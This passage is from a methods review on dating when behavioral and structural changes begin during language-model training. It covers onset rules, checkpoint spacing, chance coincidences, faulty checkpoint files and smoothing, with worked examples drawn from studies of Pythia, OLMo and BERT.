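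The maximum also depends on when training stops. Suppose accuracy is 10% at step 1,000 and gains 10 points with every doubling of training time. If training stops at step 8,000, accuracy peaks at 40% and the half-maximum onset is step 2,000. If training continues to step 128,000, accuracy reaches 80% and the onset moves to step 8,000, even though the early curve is the same. An absolute threshold of 20% gives step 2,000 in both cases.

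Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on this choice in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, which asks whether different language models learn tasks in the same order. They wrote 91 small tasks and scored them all by exact match. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string or naming a capital city, and 38 chain simple tasks together. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens each, using about 20 checkpoints per model. They describe the checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 evenly spaced checkpoints across a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

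The comparison of onset rules covers nine models, which make 36 pairs. For each pair, the Spearman rank correlation measures how similar the two models' orders of onset are. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Onset rule | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint at 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
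| Half of the model's best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Every row uses the same tasks and models. The models seem to share a curriculum under the absolute rules, but some pairs have almost nothing in common under the relative rules.

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds fail because they depend on each model's best accuracy, which is surely part of the reason. A weak model can reach half of its best accuracy early without being able to do the task. Their further claim that a stronger model may never meet the same criterion can't be right as stated, because every model reaches any fraction of its own best at some point. Small tests probably make the problem worse. Basic arithmetic has 10 questions and several logic tasks have 12. If a model's best score is one right answer out of ten, a single lucky answer brings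 it to its maximum and so past the halfway threshold.

Under the absolute rules, Liu and colleagues put every task that never reaches the threshold into one bin at the end of the order, so shared failures raise the correlation between models. If two models fail the same 40 of the 91 tasks and learn the other 51 in unrelated orders, their expected rank correlation is still about 0.81. With 12 shared failures, it is about 0.34. The suite has a dozen tasks that end by reversing a word, and accuracy on compositions with reversal was usually zero throughout training, so some of the high correlation reflects which tasks the models learn at all. Correlating only the tasks that both models learn would isolate agreement about order. Shared failures raise the correlation less under relative rules, because these assign an onset to any task with at least one right answer.

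Liu and colleagues also argue that their absolute thresholds are above chance for every task. This is true of the 80% threshold, but a model that always answers "True" could score around 50% on a true-or-false task.

For measuring a lag, thresholds set at a fraction of each marker's rise are easier to compare than absolute thresholds, provided that both markers have leveled off and each rise is much larger than the noise. Measuring a lag usually means comparing accuracy with something like an attention score, and 0.5 on one scale has no particular relation to 0.5 on the other. An absolute threshold suits Liu and colleagues' comparison because they compare one marker, accuracy, across models, and 50% means the same thing in each.

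### Steepest slope and greatest acceleration

Slope rules need no threshold. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, whatever its floor and ceiling. But differences between checkpoints are noisier than the values measured at each checkpoint. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation s, the difference between two neighboring values has a standard deviation of 1.41s, and a change in slope, which involves three values, has one of 2.45s.

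Dense checkpoints can make the steepest slope harder to locate. An accuracy curve with a width of 200 steps rises by at most 0.06 between checkpoints 50 steps apart. If each checkpoint has noise of 0.05, the differences between checkpoints have noise of 0.07, so the steepest measured slope can appear almost anywhere on the curve. The curve rises by 0.46 across its middle 400 steps, which is easy to distinguish from noise. A slope rule therefore needs to specify the number of steps over which to measure the slope.

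When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, researchers must also choose whether to account for the spacing. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) averages neighboring values and takes the largest increase from one smoothed value to the next, ignoring how far apart the checkpoints are. Suppose a marker is at 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70 at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Without smoothing, the largest increase is between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the steepest rise per step is between 256 and 512. With checkpoints at doubling intervals, this rule in effect finds the steepest slope against the logarithm of training time. That may be what a researcher wants, but the behavioral and structural markers need the same time scale.

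*Coupled Scaling* also ranks tasks by the area under the accuracy curve, with a larger area counting as earlier. This ranking depends on how high accuracy rises as well as when. A task that jumps to 60% a fifth of the way through the record has an area of 0.48, so it ranks as later than one that jumps to 100% halfway through, which has an area of 0.50. The area also gives every task a rank, even one the model never learns, whereas the max-slope rule returns no onset when accuracy doesn't improve and the threshold rule returns none when accuracy never reaches the threshold.

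The best-known use of acceleration is in Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. The structural marker was the share of words for which the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the right partner. The behavioral marker was accuracy on BLiMP. For each marker f, the onset is the time t that maximizes

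[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the slope just after t minus the slope just before it, so the rule selects the sharpest upward bend. Chen and colleagues call the bend in the attention marker the structure onset and the bend in BLiMP accuracy the capabilities onset. They illustrate the rule with Δ set to 5,000 steps.

For a small Δ, the bend in a logistic curve comes 1.3 widths before the midpoint, when the rise is 21% complete, so the rule marks the start of a change. A large Δ moves the onset earlier. For a marker with a width of 500 steps, a Δ of 5,000 steps puts the onset about 2,700 steps before the midpoint, compared with about 660 for a small Δ.

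In all three runs, the structure onset came before the capabilities onset, and both occurred during a steep fall in the loss between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention marker jumped and leveled off while the loss was still falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply in the second part of the fall. The order therefore doesn't seem to depend on dating the structure by the start of its jump. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the two accuracies with continuous scores, which makes it less likely that the scoring method produced them.

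The choice does matter in another set of runs, where Chen and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded the grammatical attention pattern from the beginning. The capabilities onset then came after the structure onset but before the structure had leveled off, so structure leads if we measure from the start of the structural change, and behavior leads if we measure from its completion. They take this as a sign that the structure only has to reach some level, not settle, before the ability appears.

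When the attention pattern was suppressed throughout training, neither onset was clear and no onsets were marked. The formula would still have returned a step, since every curve has a point where it bends most. A slope or acceleration rule therefore needs a separate test of whether a change happened.

Chen and colleagues also looked at five public BERT runs with intermediate checkpoints. The attention marker jumped and BLiMP accuracy rose within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to time the jump or show a clear bend in accuracy.

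### First crossing or lasting change

A rule that dates onset to the first threshold crossing is biased toward early dates, because a single score raised by chance can cross the threshold. Suppose a network's true accuracy stays at 40% for 20 checkpoints, and the researcher tests each one on 100 fresh questions. The chance of scoring 50% or more is about 2.7% at any given checkpoint, but about 42% for at least one of the 20. Requiring three such scores in a row lowers the chance of a false onset to less than one in 2,000, though the reduction is smaller if fluctuations persist from one checkpoint to the next.

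The bias matters most when it affects only one marker. *Coupled Scaling* keeps the same worked examples in the prompt at every checkpoint for simple tasks, but draws new random ones each time for composite tasks. The extra noise would tend to make the composite tasks' first crossings earlier. The paper notes that sampling noise could explain the whole order in some comparisons.

*One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) addresses the same problem across a network's layers instead of training steps, locating the layer at which some information becomes available. It requires several consecutive layers above a threshold rather than using the highest point of the curve, because the maximum of many noisy estimates is partly luck. It also cites earlier statistical work showing that the first threshold crossing is a biased estimate of the onset and recommending change-point detection, which looks for the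 place where the whole series shifts. The paper kept the simpler threshold rule because it was preregistered.

Requiring a change to persist makes it hard to date onsets near the end of the record. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) uses a strict version of this requirement. For each of many constructs, it finds the 5% of neurons that carry the construct at one checkpoint and measures what fraction of them still do at a partner checkpoint. The construct has settled once this fraction crosses a threshold and stays above it to the end. A crossing in the last two checkpoints is censored because at least two checkpoints must follow it, and a series that starts above the threshold gets no date because at least one checkpoint must fall below the threshold before the crossing.

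In this study, the rule for dating when constructs settle also produced a coincidence. In its first version, the partner could be any checkpoint with 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens, and twelve constructs settled at the same checkpoint, at 1.527 trillion tokens. The checkpoint was not faulty, but the fraction of neurons kept depends on how far away the partner is. For one construct at one checkpoint, it was 0.717 with a partner at 1.25 times the tokens and 0.611 at 1.56 times. If the available partner is closer for one checkpoint than for the previous one, many constructs can cross the threshold together without any change in the network. The revised rule requires the fraction to stay above the threshold at every available distance, and the date to be the same when the partner is a fixed number of steps away.

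Requiring a metric to stay above the threshold until the end of training isn't always right. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), small networks fell back below 95% test accuracy long after grokking. To select checkpoints from before the transition, the study therefore used the first time each run passed 95%. Selecting every checkpoint below 95% would have included late ones from networks that had already grokked, and using the last crossing would have dated the transition by the final dip. When measuring a lag, it is usually a reasonable compromise to require about three consecutive checkpoints above the threshold, because neither a single spike nor a much later dip changes the onset.

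### Age of acquisition and curves that turn back

Research on word learning has long dealt with irregular curves. In studies of children, a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of the children produce it. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, applied this idea to networks, using 611 words, four architectures and about 200 checkpoints. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a word where it occurs. A word counts as learned when its surprisal has fallen halfway from the level expected by chance to the lowest level the network reaches. This applies the fraction-of-the-rise rule to a falling curve, and it uses chance as the starting level so that the result doesn't depend on a noisy first checkpoint. They read the training step from a fitted curve and report its logarithm.

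The halfway point is less meaningful when learning happens in stages. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, found that a word's surprisal often plateaus at a level that matches the word's overall frequency, before the network learns which contexts the word belongs in. The halfway rule dates the learning of frequency if the halfway level lies above this plateau, and the learning of context if it lies below. Two words could therefore get very different dates just because their halfway levels fall on different sides of their plateaus.

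Some curves also reverse. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked individual words in particular sentences and found that the network sometimes learned to predict a word and later got worse at it. They date acquisition at the first halfway crossing of the fitted curve and report forgetting as a separate number. Separating the two is sensible when measuring a lag, because an induction head that later turns into another kind of head still formed, and a rule that requires a high score until the end of training would give it no onset.

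Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, dropped the threshold. They tracked nine markers for each word, including its surprisal in places where it doesn't belong, and several of these neither rise nor fall consistently. Their rule, based on Cauchy sequences, takes the earliest checkpoint after which any two values of the marker differ by less than a tolerance ε. It works for a curve of any shape because it identifies when the marker stabilizes.

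The result depends on the tolerance ε, and not every word settles. With very small tolerances, up to half of the curves from the smallest training set never settled. At the value Ficarra and colleagues chose, 0.07, the curves for "water" settled for seven of the nine markers in one run on the largest set. For one marker, only 197 of the 262 words they analyzed settled in all three runs. Taken literally, the formula always gives a date, because the final checkpoint can't differ from itself. A settling rule therefore also needs a minimum stretch of stable checkpoints at the end.

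The settling rule dates the end of a change, so it can produce a lag between two curves with the same midpoint. In the two-width example, with ε at 5% of the rise, the head's score settles at step 1,147 and accuracy at step 1,589, a lag of +442 steps. Dating accuracy by settling but the head by its midpoint increases the lag to +589. When one marker is too irregular for a threshold, researchers should date both by settling, even if the other marker's curve is smooth.

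## Choosing checkpoints and reading what their spacing allows

Once a researcher has chosen how to score each marker and define its onset, each change happens at a specific training step, but the saved checkpoints only narrow that step to a bracket, the gap between two consecutive checkpoints. The arithmetic below shows what can be inferred from two brackets about the lag between the changes. It assumes that each marker crosses its threshold once and that noise doesn't push the crossing into another gap.

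### Evenly spaced checkpoints

Suppose the checkpoints are h steps apart and the gaps between them are numbered in order. If the structural onset falls in gap i and the behavioral onset in gap j, the behavior lags the structure by between (j − i − 1)h and (j − i + 1)h steps. The lower bound corresponds to the structure forming at the end of its gap and the behavior at the start of its gap, and the upper bound to the opposite case. If both onsets fall in the same gap, the lag is between −h and +h, so their order is unknown. If they fall in neighboring gaps, their order is known because a checkpoint lies between them, but they could be anywhere from almost 0 to 2h steps apart.

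Researchers usually date each onset to the first checkpoint after it and subtract the two dates. This distorts any true lag d shorter than the checkpoint spacing h. Suppose the structure forms u steps after a checkpoint, with every u from 0 to h equally likely. The behavior follows at u + d, which falls before the next checkpoint if u is less than h − d. The recorded lag is therefore zero with probability 1 − d/h and h otherwise. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps and a true lag of 200, the recorded lag is zero in 80% of cases and 1,000 steps in the other 20%. Longer lags are also distorted, but less in proportion to their length. A lag of 1,200 steps is recorded as 1,000 in 80% of cases and as 2,000 in the rest.

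The two errors cancel on average, since 20% of 1,000 is 200, but a single run has only one grid position, so it shows only one of them. A tie is also weak evidence that the lag is small. On the same grid, a 100-step lag produces a tie 90% of the time and a 500-step lag produces one 50% of the time, so a tie favors the shorter lag by less than two to one.

### Doubling grids

When each checkpoint comes twice as far into training as the one before, as with the 15 snapshots of Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models, the brackets limit the ratio of the two changes' dates rather than the difference between them.

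| Position of the behavioral onset | Lag in steps, checkpoints every 1,000 steps | Behavioral date divided by structural date, doubling checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap as the structural onset | −1,000 to +1,000 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Next gap | 0 to +2,000 | 1 to 4 |
| Two gaps later | +1,000 to +3,000 | 2 to 8 |
| Three gaps later | +2,000 to +4,000 | 4 to 16 |

When each checkpoint comes at twice the step count of the one before, finding both changes between the same two checkpoints shows only that the later change happened at less than twice the step count of the earlier one. The lag could be up to 512 steps if the checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,024, and up to 65,536 steps if they are at steps 65,536 and 131,072.

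On a randomly placed doubling grid, two onsets whose true ratio r is between 1 and 2 appear tied with probability 1 − log₂ r and a factor of two apart otherwise. Dong's ratio of 1.24 between the onsets of the induction head and the previous-token head would appear as a tie 69% of the time and as a ratio of 2 the other 31%. A lag of a fixed number of steps gets harder to see as training goes on. A 200-step lag appears as a tie 26% of the time if it begins at step 300 and 97% of the time if it begins at step 10,000.

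In Pythia, the step numbers of neighboring public checkpoints differ by about a factor of two up to step 2,000 but by only 10% at step 10,000, so the relative spacing is coarsest early in training, when induction heads form.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two onsets in neighboring gaps. It examines the readout, the matrix that turns a network's last internal state into a score for every token. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on that internal state) could tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but the network's own outputs were still at chance in choosing between "is" and "are". The outputs had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint used. He and colleagues say their grid cannot resolve the probe's lead over the outputs. The order is clear because the two measures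 are far apart at step 512, but the grid cannot show whether the outputs caught up a few steps later or several hundred.

A doubling grid can also make an intervention look ineffective. He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models to test what determines how fast the readout develops. When they multiplied the readout's learning rate by 0.25, 1 and 4, the median step at which its features peaked was 128, 64 and 32. When they halved the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate ramps up, the median stayed at 64. They rightly limit this finding to "our checkpoint grid", because even if the shorter warmup had made the features peak 20% earlier, the recorded step would not have changed about two thirds of the time.

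### Coincidence by accident

Two unrelated changes can fall in the same gap between consecutive checkpoints by chance. Let p_i be the probability that the structural onset falls in gap i and q_i the probability that the behavioral onset does. If the onsets are independent, the chance that they share a gap is the sum of p_i × q_i over all gaps. With 32 checkpoints and 31 equally likely gaps, that chance is 1/31, or about 3%.

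However, changes tend to cluster early in training. If 80% of all onsets fall equally across five early gaps and the rest fall across the other 26, the chance of an accidental coincidence rises to about 13%. Under these conditions, a researcher who compares one behavior with 20 unrelated structures has about an 80% chance of finding at least one that coincides with it.

Real onsets can cluster even more. He et al. tested, at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, whether a classifier could recognize each of 35 token categories, such as nouns for animals, from a token's row in the model's readout. Every onset fell at step 128, 256, 512 or 1,000, and 19 of the 35 fell at step 256. Two onsets drawn independently from this distribution would both fall at step 256 about 29% of the time and would share some checkpoint at least 36% of the time, so a shared onset on a grid like this is hardly evidence that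 two changes are connected.

In 33 of the 35 categories, the largest gain in accuracy came in one of the three gaps between steps 128 and 1,000. The paper calculates that a category's largest gain would fall there with probability 0.10 if every gap were equally likely. In Pythia 1B, the corresponding stretch covers four gaps, up to step 2,000, and the probability is 0.13. The gains cluster early, but these probabilities don't measure how likely two particular markers are to coincide. They also depend on counting gaps instead of steps. The three gaps make up 10% of the grid but only 0.6% of the training steps, because the Pythia grid is densest where its makers expected the most change.

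A second analysis by He and colleagues does test for coincidence. They computed six measures of change in the readout and checked whether all six were high in the same window of training. For comparison, they shifted each measure's history by a random number of checkpoints, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This preserves the shape of each history but breaks the alignment between them. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, the real alignment between steps 512 and about 1,600 was stronger than in all 200 shifted versions (p = 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 shifts). The p-value was 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B.

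This is better than assuming equal chances for every gap, but it's a lenient test. A random shift is as likely to move an early peak to late training as to another early gap, so the comparison doesn't account for the tendency of everything to change early. Shifting each history by only one or two gaps would be stricter. A researcher can also measure a few dozen markers that have no plausible link to the behavior, use their onsets to estimate p_i, and report how often they coincide with the behavior by chance.

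### A tie under a finer grid

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much a tie depends on spacing, because it measures the same change on two checkpoint grids.

Their task uses a small invented grammar. A prompt might define the endings -or for "big", -il for "small", -um for "one" and -nak for "many", then show made-up words for three of the four combinations. The network has to supply the fourth, say "big many", for the new word "wug". Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the closest example, a "big one" word ending in -or-um, gives wug-or-um. Every prompt has new words and endings, so the network can't memorize the answers. The behavioral marker is the share of prompts on which the network gives the right form a higher probability than any of the other three combinations, so random guessing would score 25%.

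The other marker, D, measures which part of the prompt controls the answer. Let m be the log-probability of the right form minus that of the copied form. Yang and colleagues stop the network from attending to the ending in the closest example and record the absolute change in m. They do the same for the word in the question that names the requested value ("many"). D is the first change minus the second, averaged over prompts. It is positive when the closest example has more control and negative when the requested value does. D serves as the structural marker here, although it measures the effect of a connection inside the network rather than the connection itself.

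During the pretraining of several models, D changed sign hundreds of billions of tokens before accuracy rose above chance. Yang and colleagues tested whether the same order would appear when they trained a model directly on the task. They fine-tuned the finished Pythia-1.4B, which usually copies, for 2,000 steps with two random seeds. They predicted that D would become clearly negative at least 250 steps before accuracy was clearly above 25%.

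In both runs, both markers had crossed by the first evaluation, at step 250. This was enough to reject the prediction, because two onsets between steps 0 and 250 can't be 250 steps apart. The onsets could still be separated by any shorter lag, with either marker first.

Yang and colleagues then evaluated the model every 10 steps instead of every 250. Accuracy cleared chance at step 10 or 20, and D turned negative at step 20 in both runs. If accuracy first cleared chance at step 10, behavior changed first, by less than 20 steps. If both changes first appeared at step 20, their order is unknown, but the lag is at most 10 steps in either direction, down from 250.

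The order at this spacing also depends on the onset rule. Accuracy only has to reach 25% to clear chance, and it passed 90% by step 50. If the threshold were halfway up the rise, accuracy's onset could come after D changes sign.

Yang and colleagues found a similar tie in their continued-pretraining experiments, but they read somewhat too much into it. They trained a 360-million-parameter model on ordinary text mixed with synthetic documents that gave it practice at the task. One version of the documents had questions about combinations not shown in the document, and the other had questions only about combinations that were shown. Both versions had changed the model's behavior by the first checkpoint, after about 50 million tokens. The researchers take this tie as a sign that the cause is something the two versions share, but the recorded dates would be the same if one version had needed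 5 million tokens and the other 45 million. The similar scores at the end of training better support their conclusion.

### Resolved and unresolved orders in the same study

The same set of checkpoints can show the order of one pair of changes but not of another, and Xu's comparison of three models has examples of both. Xu asked whether induction heads form at the same time as attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Xu dates the sinks in each model to the first checkpoint at which at least half of all heads qualify.

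In OLMo 1B, the induction circuit formed between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and sinks reached 50% between 117 and 264 billion. Two whole checkpoint gaps separate these brackets, so the induction circuit came first, by 94 to 254 billion tokens. Xu summarizes the result as an 11.5-fold difference, which is the ratio of the brackets' upper ends, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 5-fold to 26-fold. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of changes in the study.

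| Changes compared | First bracket, billions of tokens | Second bracket, billions of tokens | Reported ratio | Ratios the brackets allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: induction circuit, then sinks at 50% | 10–23 | 117–264 | 11.5 | 5 to 26 |
| OLMoE: induction circuit, then sinks at 50% | up to 20 | 104–419 | 21 | 5 or more |
| Pythia: variety in one head's output, then its induction score | 0.13–0.54 | 1.1–6.3 | about 12 | 2 to 47 |
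| Pythia: induction circuit and sinks at 10% | 1.1–6.3 | 1.1–6.3 | tie | 0.17 to 5.9 |

The order is secure in the first three rows, but the reported ratios are much less certain. In the third row, Xu finds that a measure of how many directions a head's output uses rises one or two checkpoints before the head starts to show the induction pattern. A lead counted in checkpoints has no fixed length, because one checkpoint on this grid can mean a doubling of training time or a sixfold increase.

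The order of induction and sinks in OLMo also depends on dating the sinks at 50%. A date based on the first sink would be unreliable, because the first sink head appears at 10 billion tokens according to Xu's text, but the head counts show none as late as 52 billion.

Xu recognizes that the tie in the last row comes from the checkpoint spacing and is not evidence of a single transition. The sample skips from step 512 to step 3,000, and Xu writes that resolving the order would need checkpoints in between. Pythia has public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so evaluating those two would narrow the interval without any training.

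Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely we can measure the speed of a change, as well as its date. In OLMo, the share of heads that are sinks jumps from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. But these are consecutive checkpoints, and training time more than doubles between them. A smooth logistic curve in the logarithm of tokens fits the same points. A curve that passes through 7.4% and 70.3% and levels off at the final 80.9% goes from 10% to 90% of its rise between about 119 and 280 billion tokens. It also predicts almost no sinks at 52 billion tokens, where Xu found none. Xu acknowledges in the limitations section that the true rise could be smoother or sharper. The comparison with OLMoE still holds despite this uncertainty, because the share of sinks in that model was 42% after 104 billion tokens and had only reached 51% after 419 billion.

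In Li's study of the previous-token head, both changes fall between steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia has no public checkpoint between those steps, so the public files didn't allow finer sampling. Li's conclusion that "neither leads" refers to a grid with half-doubling resolution, but this gap is nearly a full doubling. A researcher could narrow it by retraining the 160-million-parameter model for its first 1,000 steps, 0.7% of the full run, and saving a checkpoint every 10 steps.

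### Changes before the first checkpoint

The order of two changes can be clear even when one is known only to have happened by the first checkpoint. In OLMoE, the induction circuit had formed by the first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and sinks reached 50% after 104 billion, so the lag is at least 84 billion tokens. If both markers have crossed their thresholds by the first checkpoint, their order can't be determined. Marin-8B was past both thresholds at its first public checkpoint, after 2.7 trillion tokens, so Yang and colleagues rightly give no order for it.

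In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a one-sided date. Xun trained linear probes on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored at least 0.99 in every model from the first checkpoint. By the same measure, the 12-billion-parameter model's own outputs scored 0.52 at step 1,000 and reached 0.91 only at the end.

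These scores support the claim that a probe can read the answer before it appears in the outputs, but not the further claim that the information is readable "essentially as soon as training begins", because by step 1,000 the models had already trained on about 2 billion tokens. The study used none of Pythia's earlier public checkpoints, which go back to step 0.

The checkpoint at step 0 matters most because it shows whether the marker has an onset. He et al. found that, before Pythia 6.9B had any training, a probe had 93% accuracy at identifying the recipient in sentences about one person giving something to another. Accuracy for comparisons between two numbers was 86% to 89% at that point. A randomly initialized network passes on enough information about its input for a probe to use. If Xun's probes also succeed at step 0, internal readability comes first only because it doesn't require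 training.

Checkpoints can miss brief changes altogether. If a marker rises and then falls back L steps later, checkpoints spaced h steps apart catch it with probability L/h when L is less than h. Xun may have caught one such change in a steering experiment, which pushed each model's activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect with pushes in random directions. Of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, only the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 moved toward the right answer by more than two standard deviations (2.49). The same model scored 0.63 at step 4,000 and −0.31 at step 16,000.

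About one of 48 normally distributed scores would exceed 2 by chance. A second set of test items gave a similar effect (2.04), but it used the same model weights. Xun treats the result as a reason to sample more densely and makes no claim about timing.

### Placing the checkpoints

The smallest lag that matters for the question should determine the spacing. A lag at least as long as the spacing can't produce a tie, so a researcher who cares about leads of 200 steps needs checkpoints no more than 200 steps apart around the onsets. Measuring the length of the lead requires closer checkpoints. A recorded lag can be wrong by up to one spacing in either direction, so measuring a 200-step lag to within 20% requires a checkpoint every 40 steps. If the ratio of the two onset times matters instead, the same reasoning applies to the ratio between neighboring checkpoints.

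Checkpoints need to be this dense only around the onsets. With public checkpoints, a researcher can first evaluate a coarse sample to find the two brackets and then evaluate the files inside them. If a marker rises steadily, testing the middle checkpoint halves the bracket each time, so six evaluations reduce a bracket of 64 gaps to one gap. If a marker fluctuates, evaluating every file in the bracket is safer. In a new run, the training program can compute the markers every few steps and save the full weights less often. This saves storage, but any marker the researcher thinks of later can be computed only at the steps where weights were saved.

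When no checkpoint exists inside the bracket, someone has to train the network through the gap again. Resuming from the checkpoint at the start of the gap requires the weights, the optimizer's state (the running averages that set the size of each weight's update), the learning-rate schedule and the order of the training data. The data order is public for Pythia, and He and colleagues used it for their small models. Without the optimizer's state, the first steps after the restart will differ from the original run, and these may be the steps of interest. As a check, the resumed run should reproduce both markers at the next released checkpoint. If it doesn't, it is a different run, and its onsets can't fill the gap in the original.

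Adding checkpoints stops narrowing the bracket once the change between neighbors is smaller than the measurement noise. For a logistic marker that rises from 0 to 1 with width w, the largest change over a short spacing h is about h/(4w). If each value has noise s, the difference between two values has noise 1.41s, and the largest change equals that noise at a spacing of about 5.7 × s × w. For the earlier curve, with a width of 200 steps and noise of 0.05, that spacing is about 57 steps. Closer checkpoints can still improve a curve fitted through all the points, but no single pair of neighbors will reliably show the crossing. Testing the network on more questions lowers s and makes closer spacing useful.

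Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, makes this comparison part of the measurement. The study follows how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, respond to elements of Python such as the for loop. A profile records how much more each neuron responds to the element in its normal role than to the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. Wilam generates two sets of prompts with the same core code but different surroundings, computes a profile from each, and uses the distance between the two profiles as the unit of noise. If the profiles at neighboring checkpoints differ by less than one unit, "no date can fall between them". The unit is probably somewhat too small, because it leaves out variation in the core code, which the two sets share. A difference barely above one unit may still be noise.

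### Checking the files

All of this assumes that each file holds the weights of the step in its name. Xun found that in a public copy of the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints, files with different step labels contained identical weights, even though they had normal sizes and loaded without an error. Xun detected the fault by computing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change, and requiring all the hashes within a run to differ. Xun then switched to an intact version of the files.

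Duplicated checkpoint files are especially misleading for researchers testing whether changes coincide. If every checkpoint over several thousand steps is a copy of the first, all markers stay flat over that stretch and then change together at the next genuine file. A researcher would see behavior and structure change suddenly and at the same time, regardless of how they changed during the run.

Hashes don't reveal a file that is unique but damaged. He et al. found a likely example at step 116,000 of Pythia 1B. They decoded the network's internal states from step 47,000 with the readouts of later checkpoints. The loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000 and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The loss spiked at the same readout for states from the end of training, but Pythia-160M showed no similar spike at that step. If only the readout is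 damaged, accuracy would drop at this checkpoint but attention scores would not, which could look like a behavioral change without a structural one. Computing the ordinary loss on a fixed text at every checkpoint and comparing each value with its neighbors would reveal a fault of this size before anyone estimates when a change occurred.

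## Smoothing, interpolating and fitting the curves

Marker values fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, and a curve rarely crosses its threshold exactly at a checkpoint. Researchers therefore often average neighboring values, interpolate linearly between checkpoints, or fit a standard shape to the whole curve before estimating when a change began. Any of these methods can shift the estimated onset by more than the lag between the behavioral and structural changes.

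### Smoothing

A trailing average replaces each value with the mean of the latest n evaluations. Those evaluations are on average (n − 1)/2 evaluations old, so on a steady ramp the smoothed curve lags the raw one by that amount. Exponential smoothing adds α times the new value to 1 − α times the previous smoothed value. The average age of its data, and so its lag on a steady ramp, is (1 − α)/α evaluations, which is 4 at α = 0.2 and 1 at α = 0.5. In some software, the setting is the weight of the previous smoothed value instead, so entering 0.2 gives a lag of only a quarter of an evaluation.

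For a sudden step from 0 to 1, the shift depends on the threshold. The table gives the shift as a number of evaluations, which is negative when the date is too early.

| Smoothing | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Steady ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing average of 5 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Centered average of 5 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Exponential, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Exponential, α = 0.2 | 0 | +3 | +10 | +4 |

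The centered average uses later evaluations as well as earlier ones, so it has no delay on a ramp but starts to move two evaluations before a sudden change.

Smoothing only one marker delays it relative to the other. If a researcher evaluates every 100 steps and applies exponential smoothing with α = 0.2 to the accuracy curve but not to the attention score, a slow behavioral change will seem to come 400 steps later than it did. Smoothing both markers identically removes most of this error, but not all of it if the curves have different shapes. At a 90% threshold, the same smoothing delays a sudden change by 10 evaluations and a long ramp by 4.

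Heavy smoothing can also hide a real difference. In the earlier example, the two curves had the same midpoint, but accuracy had a width of 200 steps and the head's score had a width of 50, so accuracy reached 10% about 330 steps earlier. If the midpoint is at step 5,000, a centered average over 2,000 steps cuts this gap to 91 steps because it makes both curves about equally wide.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) measures how much the set of components behind a task overlaps between checkpoints, and smooths this structural marker with a weight of 0.5. The text describes a weighting over all previous checkpoints, which would delay a ramp by one evaluation, but the printed formula averages only the two latest raw values, which would delay it by half an evaluation. The difference matters little for the paper's purpose of comparing how stable these sets are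 in small and large models, but it would matter to someone who used the smoothed curves to date a change.

A smoothing window with a fixed number of evaluations covers more training steps as the gaps between checkpoints grow. The 222 checkpoints in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* are about 100 steps apart at the start of training and about 24,000 apart at the end. A five-point average would span about 430 steps at the start and 93,000 at the end. Defining the window in steps, or in the logarithm of steps, avoids this problem if the window contains enough checkpoints.

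### Interpolating across a gap

Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the checkpoints on either side of a threshold θ. If the marker is m₁ at step t₁ and m₂ at step t₂, the onset is

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) · (θ − m₁) / (m₂ − m₁)

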